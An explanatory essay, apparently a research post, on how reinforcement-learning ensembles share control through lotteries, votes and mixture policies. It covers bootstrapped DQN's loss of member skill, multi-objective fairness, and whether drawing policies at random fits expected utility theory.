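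Per-step mixing does slightly better in this example because redrawing can keep both members from carrying out their first plans, and they then take the second choice they share. Half the time, the first two draws differ and the agent is back in cell 0 with one step left. Neither end is within reach, so both members choose the door. The agent reaches each end one time in eight, so each member's expected return is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1/8 = 0.525.

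### Rules that would take the door

Suppose a program compares whole policies by averaging the two members' expected returns. It takes the door, which averages 0.8, while walking to either the west end or the east end averages 0.5. By Gibbard's theorem, a rule that can reach compromises like this must give something up, and averaging gives up strategy-proofness. If West reported 1.7 for the west end instead of 1, the west end would average 0.85 and the program would choose it over the door. Losing strategy-proofness matters little for heads that don't report strategically.

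Averaging also needs a common scale. Heads trained on the same game score have one, because a value of 0.8 means the same number of points in each, but members with different goals may not. Doubling all of East's values leaves its preferences unchanged but doubles its influence on the average, and the value functions don't determine which scale is correct. Random dictatorship doesn't need a common scale because it never compares one member's values with another's.

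Letting the heads vote on each action doesn't reliably help. At the start, West votes to step west and East votes to step east, so the door gets no votes, however many copies of each head there are. The majority vote that Osband and colleagues used to evaluate bootstrapped DQN has the same problem, because an action that every head ranks a close second can't win.

The designer could instead add a third member that values each end at 0.5 and the door at 0.8, so it would choose the door. With a uniform draw among the three, West and East would each get 1/3 + 0.8/3 = 0.6. The lottery can reach a compromise only if that compromise is some member's first choice.

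### When passing up a compromise pays

If West and East disagree about facts, avoiding the door can be worthwhile. Suppose a single reward of 1 is equally likely to be at either end, and the door gives a sure 0.8. An agent that always takes the door gets 0.8 per episode and learns nothing. An agent that uses the lottery gets 0.5 on average in the first episode, learns where the reward is, and gets 1 in every later episode. The door has the higher expected total after two episodes (1.6 to 1.5), but the lottery has the higher total after three (2.5 to 2.4), and its lead keeps growing.

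Garrabrant gives an example of what can happen without this sort of exploration. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts everything correctly except that one action will get the agent eaten by wolves. If the hypothesis has enough weight, an agent that maximises its expected reward never tries the action, and neither does one that follows the largest bloc of hypotheses. Neither agent ever tests the false prediction. Thompson sampling gives every other hypothesis a chance to control the agent, so the agent eventually tries the action and finds that there are no wolves.

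When West and East have different goals, there is nothing comparable to learn. The lottery gives each member 0.3 less per episode than the door does, and later episodes never make up the difference.

### The suitcase

Even when members disagree only about facts, avoiding a compromise can lose far too much value. A commenter on Garrabrant's post describes a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, the agent can guess the code or pass. A correct guess gives 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9.

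There are a million possible codes, and at first all are equally likely. A guess has an expected reward of

(10 + 999,999 × 1) / 1,000,000 = 1.000009

so passing is better by almost 8. For a guess to be worth making for its immediate reward, the agent would have to give that code a probability of at least 8/9.

Thompson sampling never passes. It draws one code, assumes it is correct, and enters it, because a correct code earns a reward of 10. Under each of the million hypotheses, the best action is to enter that hypothesis's code and the second best is to pass. This is the same situation as the middle exit, with the million hypotheses as voters. A wrong guess eliminates one hypothesis, and the next draw is from the rest.

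If passing reveals nothing, guessing at least helps the agent find the code. The agent makes about 500,000 wrong guesses on average. Once it knows the code, it gains only 1 per turn over an agent that always passes, so it takes about 4.5 million turns in total to break even. The commenter removes even this justification in another version, where an agent that passes can also test a code and learn whether it is correct, while still receiving 9. Guessing then provides no more information than passing, but Thompson sampling still guesses until it finds the code.

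The commenter points out that following the largest bloc of hypotheses fails in the same way as the lottery. Both fail because they choose the best action separately for each hypothesis before combining those choices. A single hypothesis that the code was random, with a million equally likely values, would give expected rewards of 9 for passing and about 1 for guessing, so its best action would be to pass.

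The result for an ensemble therefore depends on what the designer puts inside each member. To account for the value of hedging, a member must average over many possibilities rather than represent one definite guess about the world. But if every member averages over everything, they all agree, and picking one at random no longer produces exploration.

In reply, Garrabrant suggests that the hypotheses could bargain directly. In Nash bargaining, a standard model from game theory, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over a zero point, meaning what each gets without a deal. If the zero point is 0 for both members, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the door in the corridor and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the lottery, so they take the door.

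As Garrabrant says, the answer depends on the zero point, which is a problem. Without the door, if the zero points are equal, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the ends. If East's zero point is −1 instead of 0, the product is largest when the agent always goes west. Thompson sampling partly avoids this problem by converting each hypothesis's preferences into the probability that the agent takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, and this probability has a natural zero.

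### When a mixture beats the compromise

In the corridor, both members do better under the compromise than under the lottery. In other cases the lottery can be better for both, which is why researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning use mixture policies. In their setting, the environment returns a list of rewards, one for each objective, instead of a single number. A policy's expected return is therefore also a list, and one policy may do better on the first objective while another does better on the second.

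*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) uses a small example called Space Traders. A trader must carry a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. The two objectives are to complete the trip and to minimize time. On each leg, the trader chooses among three routes. The indirect route is slow and always safe, the direct route is faster and fails 10% of the time, and teleportation takes no time and fails 15% of the time. The trader wants the fastest policy that succeeds more than 88% of the time.

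| Policy | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Teleport out, indirect route back | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct route out, indirect route back | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect route both ways | 100% | 22 |
| Mixture: 65% the first policy, 35% the third | 90.25% | 13.225 |

Of the nine policies that always choose the same route from the same planet, flying direct and returning by the indirect route is best for this aim. The mixture in the last row is better on both objectives. Its chance of success is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.9025, and its average time is 0.65 × 8.5 + 0.35 × 22 = 13.225. Lowering the probability of the slow, safe policy to slightly more than 20% cuts the average time to about 11.2 and still meets the 88% requirement.

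A mixture of the two extreme policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so a compromise is better only if it lies on the better side of that line. In Space Traders, a mixture with a 90% chance of success takes 13 on average and the compromise takes 14.5, so the mixture is better. In the corridor, an even mixture gives each member 0.5 and the door gives each 0.8, so the door is better. If both members valued the door at only 0.4, the lottery would be better for both.

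A mixture policy is also easy to learn, because each of its members can be the best policy for some fixed weighted sum of the objectives, and an ordinary learning program can find that policy. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, note that a set of such policies is enough to construct all the best trade-offs available to stochastic policies, which choose partly at random.

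Directly learning a policy that respects the threshold can go wrong. Vamplew and colleagues describe a program that applies the 88% test separately on each planet. On the second planet, the direct route back passes the test with 90% and is faster than the indirect one, so the program chooses it. Only the indirect route is then safe enough for the outward leg. The resulting policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 on average, which is 5.4 more than the compromise with the same chance of success. The program doesn't account for how a risk on the way out should change its choice on the way back. A draw between two complete policies avoids this problem because each policy already fixes both legs.

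### Lopsided episodes

No single trip matches the averages in the table. With the 65/35 mixture, about two trips in three carry a 15% risk of failure, which is above the 12% the trader allows, and the others are slow but have no risk of failure. If each trip carries a different customer's goods, some customers bear all the risk. Vamplew and colleagues warn that policies that vary this much may not suit every context, and that a more consistent result may be preferable.

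The field distinguishes two ways of scoring a policy. Let f be a function that turns a list of returns into a single utility. The scalarised expected return applies f to the average returns:

f(average return)

The expected scalarised return applies f to each episode and then takes the average:

average of f(return)

The two are equal if f is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies differently. For example, f could be the smaller of West's and East's returns, so that a result is only as good as it is for the member that does worse.

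| Procedure | Average returns | f of the averages | Average of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| West always in control | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The lottery is much fairer than an ordinary dictatorship by the first measure but no better by the second, because in each episode one member gets nothing.

The appropriate measure depends on who bears the results. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of commuters choosing between a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. One commuter has a monthly budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time. Suppose the train always makes this commuter late. Taking the taxi three days in four meets the requirement at an average cost of 16.25, and a lottery with those odds would come close over a long enough period. Another commuter can never be late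 and so has to take the taxi every day. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about medical treatment, since a patient who is treated once cares about the result of that one episode.

The choice also matters in Space Traders. If every trip had to meet the threshold, the trader would need to take the safe route both ways, with a time of 22.

### Fairness and stochastic policies

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) applies this distinction to fairness by scoring policies with a generalised Gini welfare function. The function sorts the expected returns from lowest to highest and sums them with decreasing weights, so the objective with the lowest return counts most. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, West's policy alone scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the corridor, while the lottery scores 0.5 and the door scores 0.8.

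They prove that for this and similar welfare functions, some stochastic policy scores at least as well as the best deterministic one. This doesn't guarantee that randomizing helps, because a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic one. In the corridor with the door, for example, no lottery can beat always taking the door. Any gain comes from applying the welfare function to the average returns. In the corridor, West and East each score 0.2 alone, but the lottery between them scores 0.5. If we scored each episode separately, a mixture could never score higher than its best member.

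Siddique and colleagues tested three learning methods on three tasks: conserving two species, one of which eats the other; collecting resources in a small grid; and advertising seven products. They ran each method with five random seeds. The first learns deterministic policies, the second also takes account of the rewards received so far, and the third adds random choice of actions. They report that the third achieved the highest welfare scores, but in the resource task its returns were more uneven across objectives, and its welfare was higher partly because it collected more in total. The third method randomises over actions during an episode, so the experiments don't test drawing one policy at the start and keeping it for the whole episode.

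The second method suggests a different way of sharing control. In an example from the paper, one objective has already received 10 and the other nothing. The agent can now give 10 to the second objective, or 5 to each. If only future rewards count, the even split looks fairer, scoring 5 while the other option scores 2. If past rewards count too, giving 10 to the second objective leaves both with 10 and scores 10, while the even split leaves them with 15 and 5 and scores 7.

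An ensemble could keep a similar record across episodes. The rule Mutný and colleagues tested does this by running whichever member is furthest behind its share. Over two episodes of the corridor without the door, a fair lottery picks the same member both times with probability 1/2, which leaves the other with nothing. Taking turns removes that risk and keeps each member's expected return at 0.5 per episode.

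## How sharing control and data affects each member's skill

A share of control is worth less to a member that plays badly, and sharing control can make members play worse. In a ten-member ensemble with a shared replay buffer, each member acts in about a tenth of the episodes but trains on all of them, so about nine tenths of its training data comes from the other members' policies.

### Training on other members' episodes

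Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose. DQN always learns partly off-policy, because its buffer contains steps from earlier versions of its policy. Those versions usually resemble the current one, but the other members of an ensemble may act quite differently.

Suppose all ten members have learned that the west end of the corridor gives a reward of 1. Cell −2 has a side door that ends the episode with no reward. Nine members walk past the door, but the tenth wrongly values going through it at 2. The buffer fills with steps into cell −2 and on to the west end, but it contains no steps through the door except those from occasional random actions. Each time the tenth member trains on a step into cell −2, its target uses the largest of its own estimates there, which is the false 2. The error then spreads back towards the start.

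A single agent with the same error would go through the door in its next episode, receive nothing and begin to correct the estimate. The tenth member waits ten episodes on average for its turn, and the error keeps spreading while it waits. Even after the member has tried the door, few steps in each training batch show the result. High estimates of untried actions can lead to useful exploration, but only if the member gets enough chances to test them.

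### Members, single agents and votes

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, measured how much skill members lose this way. They trained bootstrapped DQN with ten members on 55 Atari games and compared it with Double DQN, a single agent that uses the same update rule. Both had 200 million frames per game, five random seeds and a buffer of one million steps. Each member had its own full network, as large as the single agent's, and trained on all the data.

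They also tested four simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, with 30 seeds and a million steps per run. They trained the agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy that outputs continuous actions and a value function that evaluates those actions. They again compared a single agent with an ensemble of ten.

Lin and colleagues tested each trained ensemble in two ways. In the "individual" test, they drew one member at random for each evaluation episode, which is random dictatorship at test time, so the expected score is the average of the ten members' scores. In the "aggregated" test, the same members acted together at every step, by majority vote in Atari and by averaging their actions in the robot tasks. Both tests used ensembles trained by drawing one member per episode, so any difference between the scores comes from how the ensemble acts during the test.

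In the individual test, the ensemble did worse than the single agent in most Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks. Voting raised the ensemble's score in almost every Atari game, often by a large margin. Combining the members made up for the whole loss in many environments, such as the walking task Walker2d, but not in others.

Lin and colleagues call the members' loss of skill the curse of diversity. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it because they often reported only the combined policy's score. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat Double DQN, a randomly drawn member scored well below Double DQN.

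The size of the effect depends on the set-up. For the robot tasks, Lin and colleagues used a buffer of 200,000 steps instead of the usual million because a small buffer makes the loss in performance easier to see. For Atari, they gave the members separate networks by default, whereas the heads of the original bootstrapped DQN share their lower layers. Both choices put the members at a greater disadvantage in the main comparison than they would face in some practical systems.

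### Why a vote can beat its members

A lottery can't score higher on average than its best member, but a vote can, because it may correct a different member's mistake at each step. Suppose nine members each choose correctly between two actions 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. If an episode requires ten correct choices in a row, a randomly drawn member succeeds about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and the vote succeeds about 35% of the time.

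Real members share data and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller than this calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that one action is right for everybody. If West and East are the only voters and have rival goals, every vote in the corridor is a tie. Lin and colleagues break ties at random, which would turn the vote into per-step mixing, and the chance of reaching an end would fall to 1/4. Adding a second copy of West would break the tie, but the agent would then go west in every episode.

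### The tandem experiment

Unlike a single agent, an ensemble member generates only a small share of the data it trains on, and that data comes from a wider variety of policies. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lin and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment on passive learning and trained pairs of Double DQN agents. The active agent controlled each training episode with probability 90% and the passive agent with probability 10%. Both agents shared one buffer and trained on the same batches.

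The passive agent scored much lower than the active agent. Both trained on identical data, so the variety of that data can't explain the difference. The agents differed in how much of the data each had generated, and so in how well it matched their own policies.

We can think of a single agent as an ensemble of ten identical members. The tandem then has nine identical members and one that differs, while bootstrapped DQN has ten different members. If one member learns badly from data that nine copies of another agent generate, it should have similar trouble when nine different members generate the data.

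The passive agent trailed the active one by about as much as a randomly drawn ensemble member trailed Double DQN. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games. Lin and colleagues left nine games out of this comparison, eight of them because Double DQN scored little better than random play. When they let the passive agent act more often, its disadvantage shrank, as their explanation predicts.

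This is good evidence that a shortage of self-generated data can cause a loss as large as the one Lin and colleagues observed. It doesn't show whether the wider range of states in an ensemble's data helps or hurts, because the two agents in each pair had the same coverage. Lin and colleagues think the wider range probably helps. Members of bootstrapped DQN outscored the passive agent even though their data came from more policies and probably matched their own behaviour less well. The tandem gap was also larger than the gap between SAC and the ensemble's members in the robot tasks, perhaps because better exploration made up for part of the loss. Lin and colleagues leave a direct test of coverage to later work.

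### Attempts to restore the members' skill

A larger buffer keeps each member's own episodes for longer. In the robot tasks, this narrowed the gap for Humanoid and Walker, but a gap remained for Ant. The gap mostly persisted in four Atari games, except in Amidar, where the larger buffer badly hurt the single agent.

Reducing the number of members gives each one more episodes, and sharing more layers makes members more alike. Both changes improved individual scores in the four Atari games, but they also made the members' votes less varied, so voting helped less. The same trade-off appeared with a buffer of four million steps, except in Space Invaders, where the benefit of voting seemed to grow slightly as members shared more layers.

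Lin and colleagues also tried giving members more of their own data in training. With probability 1/2, a member's batch came only from its own episodes, and otherwise from the whole buffer. With ten members, this raises the average share of a member's own data from 10% to 55%. The change didn't reduce the loss. One likely reason is that replaying the same few episodes more often adds no new experience.

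Redrawing the acting member at every step didn't help either. Every member then generates some data in each episode, but still only a tenth of the total. The loss in skill also persisted when episodes ended each time a life was lost, which shortens each member's turn.

Masking some of the data lowered scores in the games Lin and colleagues tested, although Osband and colleagues had found that it made little difference in Breakout. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores fell because each member had less data or because the members differed more from each other.

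A designer could instead stop sharing data and train each member only on its own episodes. With ten members and 200 million frames, each would learn from about 20 million. Nachkov, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Policies for Distributional Deep Exploration*, considered a related option, training only one head, such as the one in control, on each new batch. They found that this made learning less efficient and chose to train every head on every batch.

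The most successful remedy that Lin and colleagues tried is cross-ensemble representation learning. Sharing layers may help because it makes members more alike and because the shared layers have to support several value functions at once. The method is meant to keep the second benefit without the first. Each member has a separate network, which also learns to predict the value functions of all the other members. In the corridor, West's network would have to predict East's values, so its lower layers would need to represent the eastern half well, even though West never goes there.

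With ten members, each network has ten outputs for every action. Member i's prediction of member j's value moves towards

r + γ · Q⁻ⱼ(s′, a′ⱼ)

where a′ⱼ is the action that member j would take next and Q⁻ⱼ is j's own target network. Only the member's estimate of its own value affects its actions. The other nine predictions serve to improve the lower layers.

This reduced the members' loss of skill in both Atari and the robot tasks. In Humanoid with the small buffer, the gap between the single agent and a randomly drawn member fell from roughly 3,000 points to around 500. The combined policies also improved and had the best overall results in both sets of tasks. In Atari, sharing three layers improved the individual members but not the vote.

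The extra outputs add at most 5% more parameters to the Atari networks. Lin and colleagues gave ordinary bootstrapped DQN a similar number of extra parameters and saw almost no change, so the improvement doesn't come from larger networks. But the method still needs a separate network for each member to keep the ensemble diverse. In Atari, training ten separate networks took about 3.5 days per run, compared with two days for a single agent, and training separate networks may be impractical when they are very large.

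### A lottery for exploring and a vote for acting

A lottery can therefore be useful for gathering experience but a poor way to choose actions after training. During exploration, giving one member control for a whole episode lets the agent complete a plan that a vote would block. After training, when the members share a reward, an agent using a lottery makes as many mistakes as its average member, while a vote can correct some of them.

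This complicates the explanation Osband and colleagues gave in 2016. They said bootstrapped DQN reached human-level Atari scores faster than DQN because it explored better, though its peak performance was roughly similar. Lin and colleagues conclude that in most of the games where their voting ensemble beat the single agent, most of the benefit came from voting, which has little to do with exploration.

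The exploration argument could still be partly right. Better exploration might have raised each member's score while having too little of its own data lowered it by more, and the individual test measures only the net effect. The results of Lin and colleagues also don't affect the experiments on long chains, where voting at every step failed. The exploration argument is strongest for those tasks and weaker for the average Atari game.

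Nachkov and colleagues defend the exploration explanation with a different algorithm, Bag of Policies, which also picks one head uniformly at random to control each training episode. Each head has a policy and an estimate of the whole distribution of returns, and it receives a curiosity reward for reaching states where that estimate is poor. The active head learns from its own actions, and the other heads also learn from those actions, with a correction for not having chosen them.

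With three heads, Bag of Policies scored 9,057 in Ms. Pac-Man and 5,940 in Frostbite, compared with 2,983 and 2,181 for bootstrapped DQN with ten heads. In Seaquest it scored only 2,027, less than a quarter of bootstrapped DQN's score. Nachkov and colleagues argue that deep exploration must explain the successes, since their system did better with fewer heads. But the two systems also use different learning methods, and only one has a curiosity reward, so the comparison can't show how much sampling one head per episode contributed.

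At test time, they tried drawing one head at random, taking a majority vote, and averaging the heads' action probabilities before choosing the most probable action. Averaging gave the highest and most stable scores, so they drew heads at random only during training. Their choice of test procedure agrees better with Lin and colleagues.

In all of these ensembles, the members share a single reward. When members have different goals, a vote gives control to the largest group, so the case for replacing the lottery after training is much weaker. The problem with data may also be worse. Members with the same reward can come to behave alike as they learn, which makes their data more useful to one another, but West and East would keep going to opposite ends however long they trained. Lin and colleagues didn't test rival goals, so this is an inference from their explanation. If it is right, a member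 that shares the agent controls fewer episodes and also plays less well in the ones it controls.

### Ensembles that share data without a lottery

Two systems from 2025 combine their members at every step, so no single member controls a whole episode. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) uses five different versions of DQN. The system adds up the members' Q-values, giving more weight to members with smaller recent prediction errors, and takes the action with the highest total.

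Jang and Kim try to avoid the curse of diversity by dividing up the training data. Each recorded step goes to one member, drawn at random. Members with lower prediction error on that step are more likely to be drawn. Jang and Kim call this "agency-based" sampling and describe it as giving members the experience they generated. But the actions came from the weighted sum, so no single member generated any step, and the method instead matches data to the members that already predict it well.

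Jang and Kim tested the system on 26 Atari games in which the goal or the amount of randomness changed every 200,000 steps. It had a win rate of 50.5%, against 22.6% for the next best of the four systems. A version that selected members at random performed similarly to the weighted one, which suggests that the weighting contributed little. They claim to have resolved the curse of diversity, but their main comparisons are between whole systems. Those comparisons don't establish that each member plays as well as it would have if trained alone, which Lin and colleagues measured in their individual test.

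Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of agents that must coordinate, for example to lift a heavy object together. Each agent has an ensemble of five value functions. During training, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

average estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates

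where β sets how strongly disagreement attracts the agent. Disagreement tends to be high where the reward depends on what the other agents do, so the rule directs exploration towards actions that need coordination. At test time, each agent's value functions vote.

In a food-gathering task, Schäfer and colleagues found that voting among trained value functions gave more robust results than following just one of them. The advantage of voting therefore extends to an ensemble that never used a lottery. In a warehouse task, the benefits of adding value functions levelled off at five, and eight sometimes did worse, perhaps because a larger ensemble needs more data.

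In *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) measure how much one policy can learn from another's data. They train robot controllers in 24,576 simulated environments at once, divided among one leader policy and five followers. Each policy controls every episode in its own block of environments, rather than being drawn at random for each episode. The leader also learns from the followers' data.

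To do so, it multiplies each follower's step by an importance weight w, the probability that the leader would have taken the action divided by the probability that the follower took it. When the policies differ, a few steps get very large weights and most count for little. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose West and East each take their own direction 90% of the time, and West learns from East's steps in cell 0. A step east has weight 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and a step west has weight 0.9/0.1 = 9. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is about 8.1, so 100 of East's steps are worth about 12 of West's own.

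Shitanda and colleagues compare an earlier leader-and-follower method, SAPG, with their own version, CPO. CPO penalises followers for moving too far from the leader. The penalty uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small divergence guarantees that the weights stay close to 1 on average. To stop the followers from becoming alike, CPO also rewards them for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart.

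On a simulated robot hand task, the effective sample size under SAPG was about 2% of the actual sample. Under CPO with the classifier reward switched off, it ranged from 76% with the weakest penalty to 94% with the strongest. The table gives average final scores over five seeds for four tasks. It includes PPO, a standard method that trains one policy in all the environments, for comparison.

| Task | PPO, one policy | SAPG | CPO |
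|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hand | 10,661 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Reorientation, one arm | 1.04 | 38.79 | 43.75 |
| Reorientation, two arms | 1.41 | 5.11 | 35.30 |
| Regrasping | 0.76 | 37.20 | 37.44 |

CPO did much better than SAPG in the two-arm task but about the same in regrasping, where SAPG's followers had already stayed fairly close to the leader. Both methods beat the single policy in all four tasks, so learning from other policies can help a lot on balance. The leader also has more data of its own than a member of a ten-member lottery. Each of its updates combines its own block with that of one randomly chosen follower, so about half of the data comes from its own actions.

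The best amount of diversity seems to depend on the task. In the simpler walking tasks, learning was fastest with a third method, which trains several policies separately and periodically replaces the worst. Broad exploration was enough for these tasks, and keeping policies close together helped less.

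## Whether the lottery is one coherent agent under expected utility theory

In expected utility theory, an agent assigns a numerical utility to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. An agent is coherent in this sense if one utility function and one set of beliefs can account for all its choices. A system that draws one policy from an ensemble for each episode can be coherent at one level of choice and not at another. The three levels are the actions within an episode, the decision to choose the episode's policy by lottery, and the sequence of policies across episodes.

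### Within an episode

If the drawn member's Q-values are the correct expected returns for some beliefs about the environment and some reward function, its greedy policy maximises expected utility given those beliefs and rewards. West walks west three times, as an agent would if it were certain that the only reward lay in the west. PSRL meets this condition because it solves the drawn model completely.

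The heads of bootstrapped DQN meet this condition only roughly. Until training has made a head's estimates for successive steps consistent, its estimate for one step may be 1 while its estimates for the following steps imply a lower value. In that case, no single set of beliefs is consistent with all of the head's estimates.

Even a perfectly consistent member acts on its own beliefs, which may differ from the system's. PSRL may assign probability 1/2 to a reward in the west and still send the agent there as if the reward were certain, even past a door worth 0.8. The episode is coherent under the drawn hypothesis, so any argument that the system as a whole is coherent has to rest on the decision to draw a hypothesis at random.

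### Why a lottery can't beat its best member

Let U(πₖ) be the expected utility of giving policy πₖ the whole episode, with the same beliefs and the same utility function for every k. If the system draws member k with probability pₖ, then

U(lottery) = p₁U(π₁) + p₂U(π₂) + … + p_K U(π_K)

Let M be the largest U(πₖ). The lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the U(πₖ), so it is at most M, and it equals M only if every member with a positive chance of selection has utility M. An expected-utility maximiser may therefore draw lots when it is indifferent, but it never strictly prefers the lottery to the best member policy.

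Suppose the agent believes that a single reward of 1 lies at the west end with probability 0.9 and at the east end with probability 0.1. Always going west has an expected reward of 0.9. Thompson sampling goes west 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The result also covers policies that randomise at each step, since by Kuhn's theorem each is equivalent to a lottery over complete plans.

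The independence axiom, one of the assumptions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility, leads to the same conclusion without any numbers. It requires an agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B. If each is mixed half and half with A, the first mixture is A and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B, so the agent must be indifferent between A and the coin toss. Strictly preferring the toss would violate the axiom. Garrabrant rejects the axiom partly for this reason, and the next section covers his argument.

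When members have conflicting goals, the calculation needs a utility function for the system as a whole. One candidate weights West's return by w and East's by 1 − w. West's policy is then worth w, East's is worth 1 − w, and the lottery's value lies between the two. Unless w is 1/2, one of the two policies has higher expected utility than the lottery.

The proof assumes that utility depends on what happens in the episode and not on how the system chose the policy. It also assumes that the environment responds to the policy and not to the use of a lottery. Some defences of the lottery deny one of these assumptions, while others accept the proof and argue that the best member policy is too hard to find.

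### Counting what the agent learns

The same proof works for a whole run of episodes, so it also covers drawing lots to learn something for later episodes. Let each option be a complete learning plan without randomness, which states what policy to follow in every episode after every possible record of the earlier ones. A program that draws lots as it goes is running a lottery over such plans, so its expected total return, which includes the value of anything learned along the way, is an average of theirs. At least one of the plans therefore does as well or better.

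In the corridor with the 0.9 and 0.1 beliefs, walking to either end reveals where the reward is. Thompson sampling therefore earns 0.08 less in the first episode than going west, and gains no extra information. With equal beliefs, Thompson sampling and "go west first, then go wherever the reward is" both earn 1/2 in the first episode and 1 in each later one.

A plan is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected total return given the agent's starting beliefs. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares this plan with Thompson sampling on a problem where each episode is a single choice and the agent knows the reward of every action except action 2. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1, so the agent has no reason to take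 them.

Suppose both possibilities for action 2 are equally likely. If many episodes remain, the Bayes-optimal plan is to try action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps taking action 2 and has no regret. If the reward is −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with taking action 1, and it takes action 1 from then on. Expected regret is therefore 1.5.

Thompson sampling draws one of the two possibilities before each episode. Half the time it draws the good one, tries action 2 and learns the truth. Otherwise it takes action 1, learns nothing, and faces the same draw again. This amounts to a lottery over plans that differ only in when they first try action 2:

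| First trial of action 2 | Chance under Thompson sampling | Expected regret of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Episode 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Episode 3 | 1/8 | 2.5 |
| Episode 4 | 1/16 | 3 |

Each episode of delay adds 1/2 to the expected regret, because half the time the agent passes up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1. Continuing the table and averaging gives an expected regret of 2, which matches the figure O'Donoghue and colleagues report. The lottery includes the best plan but gives it only half the weight.

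Thompson sampling also ignores how many episodes remain. With these odds, a trial is worth making only if more than three episodes remain, counting the trial itself. If there is only one episode, action 1 yields 1, while Thompson sampling yields 1/2 on average.

The loss here is only half a unit in total, whether the run lasts ten episodes or ten million. In the example of the six-digit suitcase lock, the loss was in the millions. So the proof shows that the lottery isn't optimal, but the size of the loss depends on the problem.

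### Limited computing power

Finding the Bayes-optimal plan is usually impractical, because the program has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, and every later action given that observation. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a million branches after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that slot machines with independent arms are a rare exception, and that approximations to the Bayes-optimal plan can fail exponentially badly without enough computation. Thompson sampling needs only one draw and one solution per episode.

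This is a good reason for a designer to install Thompson sampling, and an expected-utility maximiser that accounted for the computation required might do so too. But it doesn't make the randomness itself valuable. Suppose the designer writes down a long list of random numbers in advance and the program uses it for all its draws. Thompson sampling's expected return is the average over all possible lists, so at least one list does as well as the average. The designer lacks the computing power to find out which lists are better and has no reason to prefer one to another before checking, so the designer is indifferent between them and can pick one at random.

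Limited computing doesn't justify every random rule either. A common alternative, Boltzmann exploration, makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. In the problem above, action 2 has an estimated reward of 0 and all the others have about 1. With 100 actions and no rescaling of the rewards, the program would have about a 1 in 270 chance of trying action 2 in each episode, whereas Thompson sampling has a 1 in 2 chance until it learns the action's true reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the problem to criticise methods that randomise without tracking the agent's uncertainty.

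### Guarantees against the worst case

A designer with no beliefs to average over may want a limit on regret that holds in every environment. By this standard a lottery can be strictly better. In one episode of the corridor with a single reward of 1, always going west has a regret of 1 if the reward is in the east. A fair coin has an expected regret of 1/2 wherever the reward is, so an agent that minimises its worst expected regret will toss the coin.

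Such an agent doesn't maximise expected utility for any fixed beliefs, though the two approaches are closely related. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a 1950 result by Wald that every admissible solution to the worst-case problem also solves the average-case problem for some prior. In the corridor, that prior puts the reward at each end with probability 1/2. Under it, the coin only ties with going west, so the strict preference for the coin comes from the worst-case rule.

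A worst-case standard doesn't always require randomness either. On the problem with one unknown action, trying action 2 immediately has a worst-case regret of 3, the same as Thompson sampling.

### Opponents who predict the agent

Suppose an opponent predicts the agent's policy and then hides the reward at the end of the corridor the agent won't visit. Any fixed policy earns 0, while tossing a fair coin that the opponent can't foresee earns 1/2 on average, so an expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer to toss.

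The weighted-average proof doesn't apply here because its second assumption is false. Going west is worth 0 as a fixed policy but 1/2 as the result of a toss, since where the opponent hides depends on whether the agent tosses. The agent is choosing between options with different consequences, which is ordinary expected-utility reasoning.

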